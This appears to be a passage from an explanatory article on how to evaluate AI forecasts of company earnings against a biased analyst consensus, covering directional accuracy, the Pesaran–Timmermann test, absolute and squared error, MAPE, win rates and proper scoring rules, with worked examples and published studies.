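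Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that betting against the companies with the most over-optimistic analysts earned about 1.5% a month after adjusting for standard risk factors. In *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) trace this profit to look-ahead bias, the use of information from after the forecasts' supposed dates. Without that bias, the profit disappears and linear models forecast as accurately as the forest. The bias may also have lowered the forest's squared errors in the table, which makes it even less likely that the forest beat a corrected consensus at the longer horizons.

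A single study's result may also depend on the choice of model. Campbell, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *Expectations Matter*, compared thousands of designs and found that 80% failed to beat the analysts. An earlier version, in Ham's *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning* (2024), describes the tests in detail. Ham combined six algorithms, from ordinary linear regression to gradient-boosted trees, with different choices of training data, tuning and inputs to produce 3,024 models. He scored their forecasts of earnings from 1990 to 2020 by absolute error as a share of the stock price. Part of the high failure rate comes from training some models to minimise squared error but scoring them on absolute error. This mismatch worsened results far more than any other design choice.

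The most informative test varied how the best version of each algorithm used the analysts' forecasts. The table shows how many of the six algorithms beat the analysts.

| What the model did | Next quarter | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast earnings without the analysts' forecasts | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast earnings with the analysts' forecasts as an input | 1 | 5 |
| Forecast the analysts' error and removed it | 6 | 6 |

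The first row is the closest real counterpart to the AI in the earnings example, which lacks some of the experts' knowledge. At short horizons the analysts' bias is small, so a less informed model loses to them. Two years out the bias is much bigger, yet only the gradient-boosted trees had enough information to beat the analysts, by about 2 cents on a $10 share. So a less informed AI can beat the experts at forecasting real companies' earnings, but this seems to be hard.

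Every model in the last row corrects the consensus, though in a more elaborate way than adding a constant. Even linear regression beat the analysts this way. Ham picked the best versions after seeing how all of them had performed, which inflates the totals, but much the same design choices performed best in each of the three decades. According to Campbell and colleagues, the best model beats the analysts by correcting their predictable errors, which it finds mainly from their previous errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the company's share price.

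This makes it harder to distinguish correcting the consensus from knowing something new. At two years, linear regression cut the error on a $10 share by about 1.5 cents and the boosted trees cut it by 6, so most of the gain came from patterns that a straight line misses. If all of that gain counts as bias removal, so does almost any AI success, because a researcher can keep adding variables to the correction afterward until it accounts for the whole gain. A fairer comparison would fix the correction in advance, using only the consensus's past forecasts and errors. An AI that improves on that correction by learning, say, that analysts overrate companies with low share prices has learned something that the record alone didn't show. But that knowledge is still mostly about analysts and would be of little use for a company that no analyst follows.

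The gains are also concentrated in companies that analysts neglect. In Ham's two-year forecasts, the best model improved on the analysts by 17 cents per $10 share among the smallest fifth of companies, and by 0.6 cents among the largest fifth, which make up 87% of the market's value. The advantage has shrunk over time, and it dipped around the end of recessions. Ham attributes the dips to analysts looking ahead, whereas the models had trained on the past. We would also expect dips if the analysts' bias changes when the economy turns and the models are still correcting for the old bias.

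*Using Machine Learning To Forecast Future Earnings* (Cui, Xu and Zhou, 2020) tested a model that used thousands of accounting, economic and market figures but no analyst forecasts. The model put companies in the correct third by next-quarter earnings growth 52.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the analyst consensus. The analysts had later news, so the gap reflects their extra information as well as their judgement.

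*The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms* (Ye, 2025), a preliminary draft on more than 200 economic shocks in 47 countries, divides the gap between human and machine forecasts into bias, noise and "soft information", meaning context and private insight that public data don't capture. Noise means that human forecasts may scatter for no good reason, which raises the variance of their errors even when the forecasters' knowledge is complete. The analysts in the earnings example don't have this handicap. To keep the comparison fair, Ye trains a separate model for each country and gives it only the information available on the date of each analyst's forecast. Ye finds that soft information gives the humans a significant advantage. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) reports something similar for predictions of stock returns. Its AI did better than most individual analysts, but the humans did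 better where institutional knowledge mattered, as with companies in financial distress.

### Is it still useful to beat the raw consensus?

One reply is that people use the raw consensus. Newspapers and websites report it, and investors judge companies against it. Ban and Mansour chose the simple average as their benchmark for this reason, and were puzzled to find so few published attempts to improve on it. If people would otherwise rely on the consensus, an AI with a squared error of 1.25 instead of 1.45 gives them a better number, and they have no reason to care whether it does so by understanding the company or the analysts.

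That seems right for anyone who can only choose between the two numbers. Most people can also correct the consensus themselves, since the record of past surprises is usually public. A firm deciding what to pay for an AI forecaster should count only its improvement over the corrected consensus, and in the earnings example there is none. The AI is worth more where a simple correction works badly, for instance for small companies with short records, or where the bias depends on many things at once.

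Professional investors may already correct for analysts' bias. Campbell and colleagues used share-price reactions to infer what investors had expected before earnings announcements. They found that investors had already allowed for most of the analysts' predictable bias, though prices could take up to nine months to reflect the rest. These investors treat the published consensus as a starting point, so an AI that merely beats it tells them little they don't already know.

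An AI that beats the consensus forecast by correcting it still needs that forecast, so a firm that replaced its analysts after seeing the AI win would lose the model's best input. When Ham's tests took the analysts' forecasts away from the models, all six algorithms did worse than the analysts for the next quarter, and five of the six did worse or no better at two years.

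## What does it show when an AI picks the right side of the consensus?

Picking the right side of the consensus shows very little if the consensus usually errs in the same direction. An AI that knows only that analysts tend to forecast too low can pick the right side as often as one that understands companies.

Directional accuracy is the share of cases in which the AI's forecast and the outcome fall on the same side of the consensus. Some companies report exactly the consensus figure, so a study also needs a rule for ties.

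Papers often report a different measure, whether the AI correctly predicted a rise or fall from last year's value. Suppose a company earned 90 cents a share last year, analysts expect 100 cents and the company reports 97. An AI that predicted an increase was right, but so were the analysts, and the AI's prediction didn't imply that earnings would miss the consensus. Only a prediction of a decrease would have put the AI on one side of the consensus, because any figure below 90 is also below 100.

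### Why 50% is the wrong yardstick

In the earnings example, the consensus is 0.67 cents too low, and the company beats it about 75% of the time. The AI's forecast is below the consensus only when its missing information, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 cents, lowers the forecast by more than 0.67 cents. This happens for about 9% of companies, so the AI predicts "above" for the other 91%.

The AI's gaps in knowledge have nothing to do with the unforeseeable noise that decides whether a company beats the consensus. Its "above" calls are therefore right 75% of the time and its "below" calls 25% of the time:

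0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 ≈ 0.70

Suppose that 150 of 200 companies come in above the consensus, which is about the same share as in the real S&P 500. An AI that picks the right side 140 times does worse than someone who always says "above" without reading anything about any company. A study that tested the AI against 50% would still report overwhelming evidence of skill, because 140 is more than five standard errors above the 100 expected from coin flips, with a standard error of about seven.

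The corrected consensus also scores 75%, because adding 0.67 cents to a forecast always produces a number above it. The AI does worse than this rule because it sometimes forecasts below the consensus, without good reason in this example.

Another way to make the test fair is to score direction against the corrected consensus. Outcomes then fall above it half the time, 50% becomes the right baseline, and the AI scores 50%. This works only if the correction uses the median error. In the earlier case where eight companies beat the consensus by two cents and two missed it by 15, the mean error is −1.4 cents. Lowering the consensus by that much still leaves eight of the ten companies above it.

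### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, offer a test that allows for the base rates. It checks whether the forecaster's calls agree with the outcomes more often than unrelated calls would. Here are the AI's 200 calls in full:

| | Company beat the consensus | Company missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI said "above" | 136 | 46 | 182 |
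| AI said "below" | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

1. Find the share of calls that were right: P = (136 + 4)/200 = 0.70.
2. Find the two base rates. The share of outcomes above the consensus is P_y = 0.75, and the share of "above" calls is P_x = 0.91.
3. Work out how often unrelated calls with these base rates would be right: P* = P_y·P_x + (1 − P_y)(1 − P_x) = 0.705.
4. Work out the standard error of P − P*. Pesaran and Timmermann subtract one variance from another, and the result simplifies to 4·P_y(1 − P_y)·P_x(1 − P_x)·(n − 1)/n², where n is the number of calls. Here that is 0.000306, and its square root is 0.0175.
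5. Divide: S = (P − P*)/0.0175 = −0.29.

If the calls and outcomes are unrelated, S follows roughly a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 is evidence of skill at the 5% level. The AI was right 140 times, while unrelated calls would have been right 141 times on average, so it showed no directional skill relative to this consensus.

The test can't score the "always above" rule, because P_x is then 1 and the standard error is zero. This seems right, since a forecaster who always gives the same answer provides no evidence that the answer responds to anything.

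Henriksson and Merton (1981) developed a similar test for investors who claim to time the stock market. Applied here, it adds the share of beats that the AI called correctly, 136/150 or 90.7%, to the share of misses that it called correctly, 4/50 or 8%. The sum is 98.7%, and a forecaster without skill would average 100% whatever the base rates. Half the sum is the balanced accuracy, 49.3%, for which the no-skill average is 50%.

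A forecaster can pass these tests and still be right less often than the constant rule. A better-informed AI might also say "below" 18 times but be right on eight of them instead of four. Its S would be 2.0, but it would get 148 calls right, against 150 for "always above". The companies it flags would miss the consensus 44% of the time, compared with 25% for companies in general. Its flags would therefore be informative, but each flagged company would still be more likely to beat the consensus than to miss it.

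Passing the test doesn't prove that the AI knows much about the companies, either. Suppose half of the 200 companies beat the consensus 90% of the time and the other half 60%. An AI that says "above" for the first half and "below" for the second will be right about 130 times, and S will be 4.9. To do this, it needs only a list of which companies beat the consensus most often. It always gives the same answer within each half, so a researcher who calculated the base rates separately for each half would find no skill.

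### GPT-4 and the direction of earnings

The best-known result of this kind is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations old. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave it companies' balance sheets and income statements, without names, dates or text, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the next year. To compare it with analysts, they used 39,533 yearly reports from 1983 to 2021. They took the median forecast that analysts issued in the month after each report and counted it as "increase" if it was above the earnings just reported. All the directions are therefore relative to last year's earnings.

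The last column below applies step 3 of the Pesaran–Timmermann test to the base rates that Kim and colleagues published.

| Forecaster | Share of "increase" calls | Share right | Share right if calls and outcomes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last year's change | 56.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| Analysts, first month | 51.8% | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| Analysts, months four to six | 51.6% | 56.7% | 50.2% |
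| GPT-4, guided step by step | 55.5% | 60.4% | 50.7% |
| Always "increase" | 100% | 56.3% | 56.3% |

Kim and colleagues did not include the "always increase" rule among their baselines. It would have beaten the analysts' first-month forecasts by more than three points and roughly tied with the forecasts the analysts made after seeing another quarter or two of results. The analysts' 53% was therefore easy to beat, but GPT-4 also did better than the rule, by four points compared with its lead of nearly eight over the analysts. It was also right about ten points more often than its base rates would explain, so it had a kind of directional skill that the AI in the earnings example lacks.

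Most of GPT-4's lead over the analysts came from step-by-step instructions to describe trends, calculate financial ratios and interpret them before answering. With a plain request for a prediction, it scored 52.3%, about the same as the analysts. On a larger sample going back to 1968, a small neural network that Kim and colleagues trained on 59 accounting figures did about as well as GPT-4 with the step-by-step instructions (60.5% against 60.3%). So the accounts held a good deal of information about next year's direction that the analysts' forecasts did not reflect.

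GPT-4 helped most where the analysts' errors were predictable. Kim and colleagues predicted those errors from features such as a company's size, debt and past losses, then compared the 25% of companies with the largest predicted errors to the 25% with the smallest. When GPT-4 predicted an increase, an actual increase was 34 percentage points more likely in the large-error group and 7.5 points more likely in the small-error group, holding the analysts' own prediction fixed. This suggests that part of GPT-4's advantage came from avoiding a known bias, which correcting the analysts' forecasts might also have removed.

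The main objection is look-ahead bias. GPT-4 was trained on text from up to April 2023, so it might have memorized how these companies fared. Kim and colleagues asked it to name the company behind each set of accounts. It was right 0.07% of the time and mostly guessed famous names such as Tesla and Amazon. Its accuracy fell to about 50% in 2008, 2009 and 2020, when a model that had memorized the outcomes should have predicted the collapse in earnings. On earnings for 2023, which could not have been in its training data, it was 59% accurate, against 53% for the analysts.

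These checks are reassuring but not conclusive. A model that fails to name a company when asked may still retain something about it, and a single year of new data is too little to separate skill from faint memory. *Caution Ahead* (2023) reports that commercial language models have significant look-ahead bias and reason poorly about numbers, and that the bias may explain much of their apparent success in accounting and finance. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a more direct check, in which the model is given only a date and asked which way a share price moved. The more probability the model puts on a definite answer, the more it is probably recalling. If its forecasts are also best in those cases, memory accounts for some of their accuracy. That check used news headlines and transcripts of earnings calls, which are much easier to recognise than anonymous accounts.

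Evidence from other models is mixed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.2% on a fifth of the full sample, close to GPT-4's 61.1%, and the two gave opposite answers in only 6% of cases. The older GPT-3.5 scored 52.3%. Kim and colleagues also cite Li, Tu and Zhou (2023), who found that ChatGPT forecast earnings less accurately than analysts when it worked from companies' press releases.

Some of the published figures also conflict. In the appendix, GPT-4 is more accurate than the neural network in every one of the 54 years from 1968 to 2021, yet in the main results the network is slightly ahead over the whole period. Both can't be true of the same forecasts. The analyst sample has a similar problem with the F1-score, which combines the share of predicted increases that happened with the share of actual increases that the model predicted. The accuracy and base rates in the table imply 64.5% for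 GPT-4, but the published score is 60.9%. Different ways of averaging might account for this. SUERF, a European finance forum, has temporarily withdrawn a policy brief by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev for revision, at the author's request and without giving a reason. The 60% figure may well survive the revision, but it is provisional for now.

### Live calls in 2026

Forecasts made before the outcome avoid the memory problem. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) scored the archived forecasts of iPulse AI, an investment research platform he is affiliated with. The forecasts date from April to July 2026 and cover 232 assets, mostly shares, over the following quarter. Ten configurations of Gemini, grouped into seven investment styles, each predicted a return, and Ramdowar averaged the styles into a "council". His baseline was no change in price, which is hard to beat for a traded asset because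 today's price is itself a consensus of traders.

The council got the direction right 48.4% of the time, while always predicting a rise would have been right 50.8% of the time. Its forecasts of the size of the move missed by 15.15 percentage points on average, against 14.99 for always predicting no change, a difference well within the range of chance. Ramdowar was testing his own platform, so he had little reason to make the result look worse than it was.

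His data also show that a directional result can depend on a small choice. When at least six of the seven styles agreed on a direction, the council was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 44.1% when fewer agreed, so agreement looked like a useful sign of confidence. These figures use the direction of the council's average forecast. When Ramdowar used the most common direction instead, accuracy in the low-agreement group rose to 54.3% and the advantage of agreement disappeared. One extreme forecast can pull the average below zero even when most styles predict a rise.

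Some AI systems are almost constant rules themselves. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. Of Claude's 1,109 calls, 1,089 were Buys. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three calls were Buys 97% of the time.

These unanimous Buys were right 8.6 points more often than the base rate in calm markets and 7.0 points more often after a fall. The models hardly ever predicted a fall, and they could answer Hold, which Zhang didn't count as a call. He took the base rate from all stocks on all days, so nearly all of the lead must come from which stocks the models chose to call, and when, rather than from skill at predicting direction. The lead may reflect good selection, or a preference for volatile technology stocks in months when those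 were rising. We can't tell which from 24 stocks and overlapping 20-day windows.

### When direction is the right measure

Directional accuracy is the right measure when someone has to take one side of the consensus and stands to gain or lose the same amount either way, as in an even-odds bet on whether a company will beat the consensus. The baseline for such a bet is "always above".

Real prices usually reflect the base rate. If everyone knows that companies beat the consensus 75% of the time, a contract that pays $1 for a beat will cost about 75 cents, and one that pays $1 for a miss about 25 cents. The table shows what three forecasters would earn on the 200 companies in the earnings example if each bet were $1 at even odds or one contract at these prices.

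| Forecaster | Calls right | Profit at even odds | Profit at 75 and 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "above" | 150 | $100 | $0 |
| The AI in the example | 140 | $80 | −$1 |
| The better-informed AI | 148 | $96 | $7 |

The constant rule earns the most at even odds, but when prices allow for the bias it earns nothing and only the better-informed AI makes money. The profit per contract at those prices is P − P*, the quantity that the Pesaran–Timmermann test measures. For the better-informed AI it is 0.74 − 0.705, or 3.5 cents. Share trading is closer to the case where prices allow for the bias, since investors seem to adjust for most of the analysts' predictable bias before earnings come out.

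Directional accuracy ignores the size of a forecaster's errors. If the AI in the example began to overestimate every company's earnings by five cents, it would never forecast earnings below the consensus. Its directional accuracy would rise from 70% to 75%, but its expected squared error would rise from 1.25 to 26.25. Anyone using its forecasts to value a company would be much worse off.

Directional accuracy also ignores confidence, so a 51% chance of a beat and a 99% chance both count as "above". In Kim and colleagues' full sample, the quarter of GPT-4's answers with the highest confidence, judged by the probabilities it gave its own words, were right 63.2% of the time, against 58.5% for the quarter with the lowest. The better-informed AI loses the most from this. Its most accurate answer for a flagged company, which has a 44% chance of a miss, is still "above", the same as for every other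 company. If it had to maximise directional accuracy, it would say "above" 200 times, and its answers would not show which companies it had flagged.

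## Does a smaller absolute error show a better forecaster?

A smaller average absolute error does not by itself show that a forecaster is better. Absolute error measures the size of each miss, which directional accuracy ignores, but a biased consensus can have a large absolute error even if the people behind it are well informed.

In the earnings example the unforeseeable noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For normal errors with bias b and standard deviation σ,

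average absolute error = σ·√(2/π)·exp(−b²/2σ²) + b·(1 − 2Φ(−b/σ))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Without bias, the formula reduces to about 0.80σ.

| Forecast | Bias | Standard deviation of the error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| AI | 0 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Corrected consensus | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

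The AI's average absolute error is 8% smaller than the raw consensus's and 12% larger than the corrected consensus's. Squared error puts the three forecasts in the same order, because the noise in this example is symmetric. Real earnings are skewed, so which forecast scores best can depend on the measure.

### Medians and means

Suppose a forecaster raises a forecast by a tenth of a cent. The absolute error shrinks by a tenth of a cent if the outcome is higher than the forecast and grows by a tenth of a cent if it is lower. Raising the forecast therefore helps as long as more than half of the possible outcomes lie above it, and the best forecast is the median outcome. For squared error the best forecast is the mean, because

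expected squared error = variance of the outcome + (mean outcome − f)²

Take again the company with a 70% chance of earning $1.10 a share and a 30% chance of a write-off that leaves it with $0.60. An AI and the analysts both know these odds exactly. The AI reports the median, $1.10, and the consensus is the mean, $0.95. Over many such companies they would score as follows:

| Measure | AI ($1.10) | Consensus ($0.95) |
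|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error, in cents | 15 | 21 |
| Average squared error, in square cents | 750 | 525 |
| Questions on which it is closer | 70% | 30% |

Readers would conclude that the AI was a much better forecaster if a study reported only absolute error, and the opposite if it reported only squared error.

A forecaster who knows more can still have a larger absolute error if they report the mean, because the median is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated an asset whose value is usually small and occasionally very large. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew exactly how the simulation worked and always forecast the mean. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days the pessimist had the smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the larger average squared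 error, 7.61 against 5.07. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported medians had an average absolute error of 0.86.

Gneiting recommends announcing the error measure beforehand or asking explicitly for a mean or a median. People who collect forecasts usually do neither. Some suppliers publish a median consensus, but this doesn't solve the problem because it is the median of the analysts' forecasts, not of the possible outcomes. If every analyst forecasts $0.95 for the company in the table, the median consensus is $0.95 too.

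Basu and Markov's defence of the analysts depends on analysts aiming at medians. *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* (2005) tests a different explanation for their bias, that errors in one direction are worse for them than errors in the other. This could also explain the low forecasts just before earnings announcements. If companies beat the consensus 77% of the time, the consensus sits near the 23rd percentile of the outcomes. Forecasting at that percentile is best for an analyst if a forecast that is a cent too high is a little over three times as bad for them as one that is a cent too low. If analysts do forecast this way, an AI with a smaller absolute error has beaten them on a measure they weren't trying to minimise.

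A machine-learning model's target depends on how its developers trained it. Van Binsbergen and colleagues used a random forest that estimates the mean, and they scored it on squared error. If the analysts were reporting medians, they would have scored somewhat worse than the forest even with the same knowledge.

A mismatch between target and measure doesn't always fully explain a larger error, though. In Ham's tests, training a model on squared error instead of absolute error increased its error by an average of 63 cents on a $10 share. That is roughly what a typical company in the sample earned per $10 share in a year, and far too much to be just the difference between a median and a mean. Training on absolute error worked better even when Ham scored the forecasts on squared error. The more likely cause is a few extreme cases in the training data, which have much more influence on a model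 that minimises squared error.

The choice of measure may also matter less in practice than these examples suggest. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* describes a large empirical study in which common measures ranked forecasting methods in nearly the same order. But those were average rankings, and the result may not hold when comparing an AI with a consensus, because there are only two forecasters, often with similar errors, and earnings are unusually prone to sudden large losses. Reporting both absolute and squared error takes little extra work, and if they favor different forecasters, the forecasters may well be aiming at different targets.

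### Percentages, scaled errors and outliers

Researchers who compare forecasts across many companies often want a measure without units, since a five-cent error means more for a company that earns 20 cents a share than for one that earns $5. The popular choice is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages |y − f|/|y|, where y is the actual value and f is the forecast.

Percentage error works badly for earnings. If analysts forecast $1.95 and the company earns $2.00, the error is 2.5%. If they forecast six cents and the company earns one cent, the error is 500%, although both forecasts missed by five cents. If the company earns zero, the percentage is infinite. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) reports infinite or undefined values for ordinary data such as Disney's monthly share returns and the sales of a lubricant.

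MAPE also favours low forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, point out that a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.68, for which the forecast with the smallest expected percentage error is 0.69. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's average percentage error was about 18 times smaller than the statistician's.

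An AI could therefore beat an honest consensus on MAPE by lowering every forecast. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* reports a similar effect in analysts' share-price forecasts. Combining methods that always gave a figure below the mean or median generally had smaller percentage errors. Methods that gave a higher figure did better when the error was divided by the forecast instead of the outcome. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), papers at leading AI conferences regularly use MAPE on data it clearly doesn't suit.

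Dividing by the share price, as Ham and Bradshaw and colleagues did, avoids most of this trouble because the price is positive and known before the outcome. Hyndman and Koehler's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead divides each error by the average absolute error of past "no change" forecasts on the same series. If a company's earnings have moved by an average of four cents from one quarter to the next, a three-cent miss scores 0.75. An average score below 1 means the forecasts had smaller errors, on average, than the past "no change" forecasts.

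MASE is an absolute error in different units, so it still favours medians. Within one company, the AI's error and the consensus's error have the same divisor, so MASE doesn't change how they compare. The AI in the earnings example would still beat the raw consensus and lose to the corrected one. Across companies, MASE changes how much each company counts, and one whose earnings hardly ever moved can count for a great deal.

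Outliers distort squared error the most. In the earnings example, the AI's total squared error across 199 companies is about 40 lower than the consensus's. Suppose a 200th company takes an unexpected write-off and earns 50 cents instead of about 100. If the AI's forecast for that company was 0.67 cents above the consensus, as it is on average, its squared error there is about 67 higher, which gives the consensus the lower total. The AI's absolute error there is only 0.67 higher, against a total lead of about 16, because two forecasts' absolute errors can never differ by more than the forecasts themselves do.

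Something similar happened in the M-competition, which compared statistical forecasting methods on 1,001 data series. Armstrong and Collopy recount that one researcher declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error, and another later found that five of the series had dominated that ranking. Whether it is a defect for a few large errors to dominate depends on how the forecasts are used. An investor who owns all 200 companies loses money on the write-off, and absolute error gives little weight to the fact that both forecasts missed it.

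### Why a win rate is directional accuracy in another form

The win rate, the share of questions on which the AI comes closer than the consensus, seems to limit the effect of outliers because each question counts only once. Armstrong and Collopy tested a version that compares each method with a "no change" forecast instead of the consensus. They ranked 11 to 13 simple forecasting methods on each of five small samples of series and checked how well the rankings agreed between samples. The average correlation was 0.70 when they ranked by win rate, 0.50 by MAPE and 0.20 by root mean squared error.

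A measure can give stable rankings and still measure the wrong thing. Even on their full samples, the win rate agreed less well with the average of all six measures they tested than any other measure except root mean squared error. They attribute this to the win rate ignoring the size of errors, and Hyndman and Koehler excluded such measures from their comparison for the same reason.

To see what a win rate does measure, call the AI's forecast a, the consensus c and the outcome y. The loss difference on squared error is

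(y − c)² − (y − a)² = 2(a − c)·(y − (a + c)/2)

The AI is closer exactly when this is positive, meaning the outcome is on the AI's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. The forecast with the smaller absolute error always has the smaller squared error too, so the result holds for both measures.

Directional accuracy measures how often the outcome falls on the AI's side of the consensus, and the win rate measures how often it falls on the AI's side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. Every win is therefore also a correct directional call, so the win rate can't exceed directional accuracy. The AI in the earnings example calls the direction correctly for 70% of companies and wins on 58%. For about 12% of companies, it picks the right side but overshoots so far that the consensus is closer to the outcome.

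The win rate is easy to exploit because the midpoint between the two forecasts moves towards the consensus as they get closer. Someone who knows nothing about any company can submit the consensus plus 0.01 cents and win whenever earnings come in more than 0.005 cents above the consensus. This happens about 75% of the time, almost as often as companies beat the consensus in the example. Yet adding 0.01 cents reduces the average absolute error only from 0.971 to 0.966 cents.

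The table compares this nudge with some other forecasts.

| Forecast submitted | Average absolute error | Wins against the consensus | Wins against the corrected consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus + 0.01 | 0.97 | 75% | 37% |
| Consensus + 0.67 (the corrected consensus) | 0.80 | 63% | – |
| Consensus + 1.34 | 0.97 | 50% | 37% |
| The AI's own forecast | 0.89 | 58% | 42% |
| Consensus ± 0.01, on the side the AI chose | 0.97 | 70% | 37% |

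The corrected consensus has the smallest error in the table but wins less often than the nudge. The AI could raise its win rate from 58% to 70% by keeping only the direction of its forecast, but its users would then get practically the raw consensus.

Counting wins against the corrected consensus removes the advantage. The nudge then wins 37% of the time and the AI 42%. Neither forecast contains extra information, so neither can win more than half the time against the corrected consensus, which is the median outcome in the example. A nudge to the corrected consensus itself would win about 50% of the time.

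Win rates also can't rank several forecasters reliably. Suppose A misses three questions by 1, 2 and 3 cents, B by 2, 3 and 1, and C by 3, 1 and 2. All three have the same average error, but A is closer than B on two of the three questions, B is closer than C on two, and C is closer than A on two. Statisticians call this comparison Pitman closeness, after Pitman, who proposed it in 1937 as a way to choose between estimators. Liu and Zhou (2026) report in *Pitman closest equivariant estimators under multivariate scale and location-scale models* that Pitman already recognised that it can produce such cycles. So if one AI beats the consensus on 60% of questions and another does so on 55%, the second may still beat the first on most questions.

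A win rate on yes/no questions has the same weakness, because a forecaster can win most of the time by moving the crowd's probability slightly towards the more likely answer.

### Language models and company filings

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reports several of these measures side by side. The study drew on 45,964 filings by US companies from 2001 to 2024 and gave 13 open language models the part of a company's quarterly report in which managers discuss its results. In one task, the models forecast the next quarter's earnings per share using the filing, the company's ranking on various financial figures and a summary of the analysts' forecasts. They gave either the earnings figure itself (the "direct" version) or an adjustment to the analysts' mean forecast (the "anchored" version).

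The strongest models in the direct version beat the median analyst on roughly 40–43% of filings. This compares a model's absolute error with the median of the individual analysts' absolute errors, not with the consensus's error. Apart from ties, an analyst picked at random would beat that median about half the time, so the models did a little worse than a typical analyst. The models would probably have done better by copying the consensus, which was in their instructions.

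The same models beat the best analyst on 22–25% of filings, which is less impressive than it sounds because analysts' forecasts tend to bunch together and earnings often land outside their whole range. When that happens, someone who flipped a coin to choose between a cent above the highest forecast and a cent below the lowest would often beat every analyst. The direct forecasts fell outside the analysts' range 59% of the time, so they had many chances to beat every analyst by luck.

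Anchoring made the forecasts more like the analysts', raising the share inside the analysts' range from 41% to 60%. But the forecasts' average absolute error increased, and Wang and colleagues conclude that making the models resemble professionals reduced their accuracy.

A deterioration that large is hard to believe for a typical company. The average error rose by 10.8, presumably in dollars per share, while the instructions limited each adjustment to $3 either way. If the models respected the limit, the consensus must have missed by nearly $8 a share on average, which is more than most companies earn in a quarter. A few companies with very high earnings per share, or faulty records, probably account for most of the figure. The rise was consistent across the 13 models, but they all forecast the same companies, so the same few outliers would have affected all of them.

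The win rates fit that reading. Anchoring added 1.2 percentage points to the share of filings on which a model beat the median analyst. That is well within the range of chance, so the typical forecast seems to have become neither better nor worse. Only one anchored model, Llama-Fin-8B, beat the median analyst on more than half of filings (52.5%). The share on which a model beat the best analyst dropped by 7.4 points, as expected when more forecasts fall among the analysts' own. Median errors, or errors divided by the share price, would show whether anchoring actually makes forecasts worse.

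These win rates are decent evidence that the models' forecasts were no closer to actual earnings than individual analysts' were. They are weak evidence on whether the models had information the analysts lacked, because averaging a forecast with the consensus can improve the consensus even if the forecast loses on most questions. They also can't be compared with the 58% in the earnings example, which is a win rate against a consensus with a known bias. Wang and colleagues forecast earnings under standard accounting rules, which include write-offs that analysts often leave out of their headline figures, and they don't report how often the outcome exceeded the consensus. Without that rate, we can't tell how well a one-cent nudge would have done.

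The models were also small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Most of the filings were old enough that their outcomes could have been in the models' training data, but any memory of them should have helped, so it can't explain why the models lost.

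## Do proper scoring rules make the comparison fair?

Proper scoring rules make the comparison fairer, because forecasters can't expect to score better by reporting a probability they don't believe. But an AI can still win by correcting a biased consensus, since an honest forecaster who knew about the bias would correct it too.

Directional accuracy and win rates offer no protection against misreporting, as the earnings example showed.

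### What makes a score proper

Metaculus explains the idea with a die. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Someone forecasting whether a fair die will show a six knows that the chance is one in six. Reporting that chance scores 0.72 on average, but reporting 5% scores 0.80 and reporting 0% scores 0.83, so the best strategy is to claim a certainty that the forecaster doesn't have.

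A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. For example, the honest forecast that a fair die will land on six is 1/6. With the log score, that forecast averages −0.45, while a forecast of 5% averages −0.54, which is worse.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a contest for AI forecasters, give a short proof for the Brier score. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the probability they report. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens, which the forecaster expects with probability q, and p² if it doesn't. So

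expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported probability p affects only (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is due to chance and doesn't depend on p.

The log score works similarly. Suppose a forecaster raises the reported probability p by a tiny amount. If the event happens, the log score improves by that amount divided by p. If it doesn't, the score worsens by that amount divided by 1 − p. A forecaster who believes the probability is q therefore expects a gain in proportion to q/p and a loss in proportion to (1 − q)/(1 − p). The gain is larger when p is below q and the loss is larger when p is above q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q.

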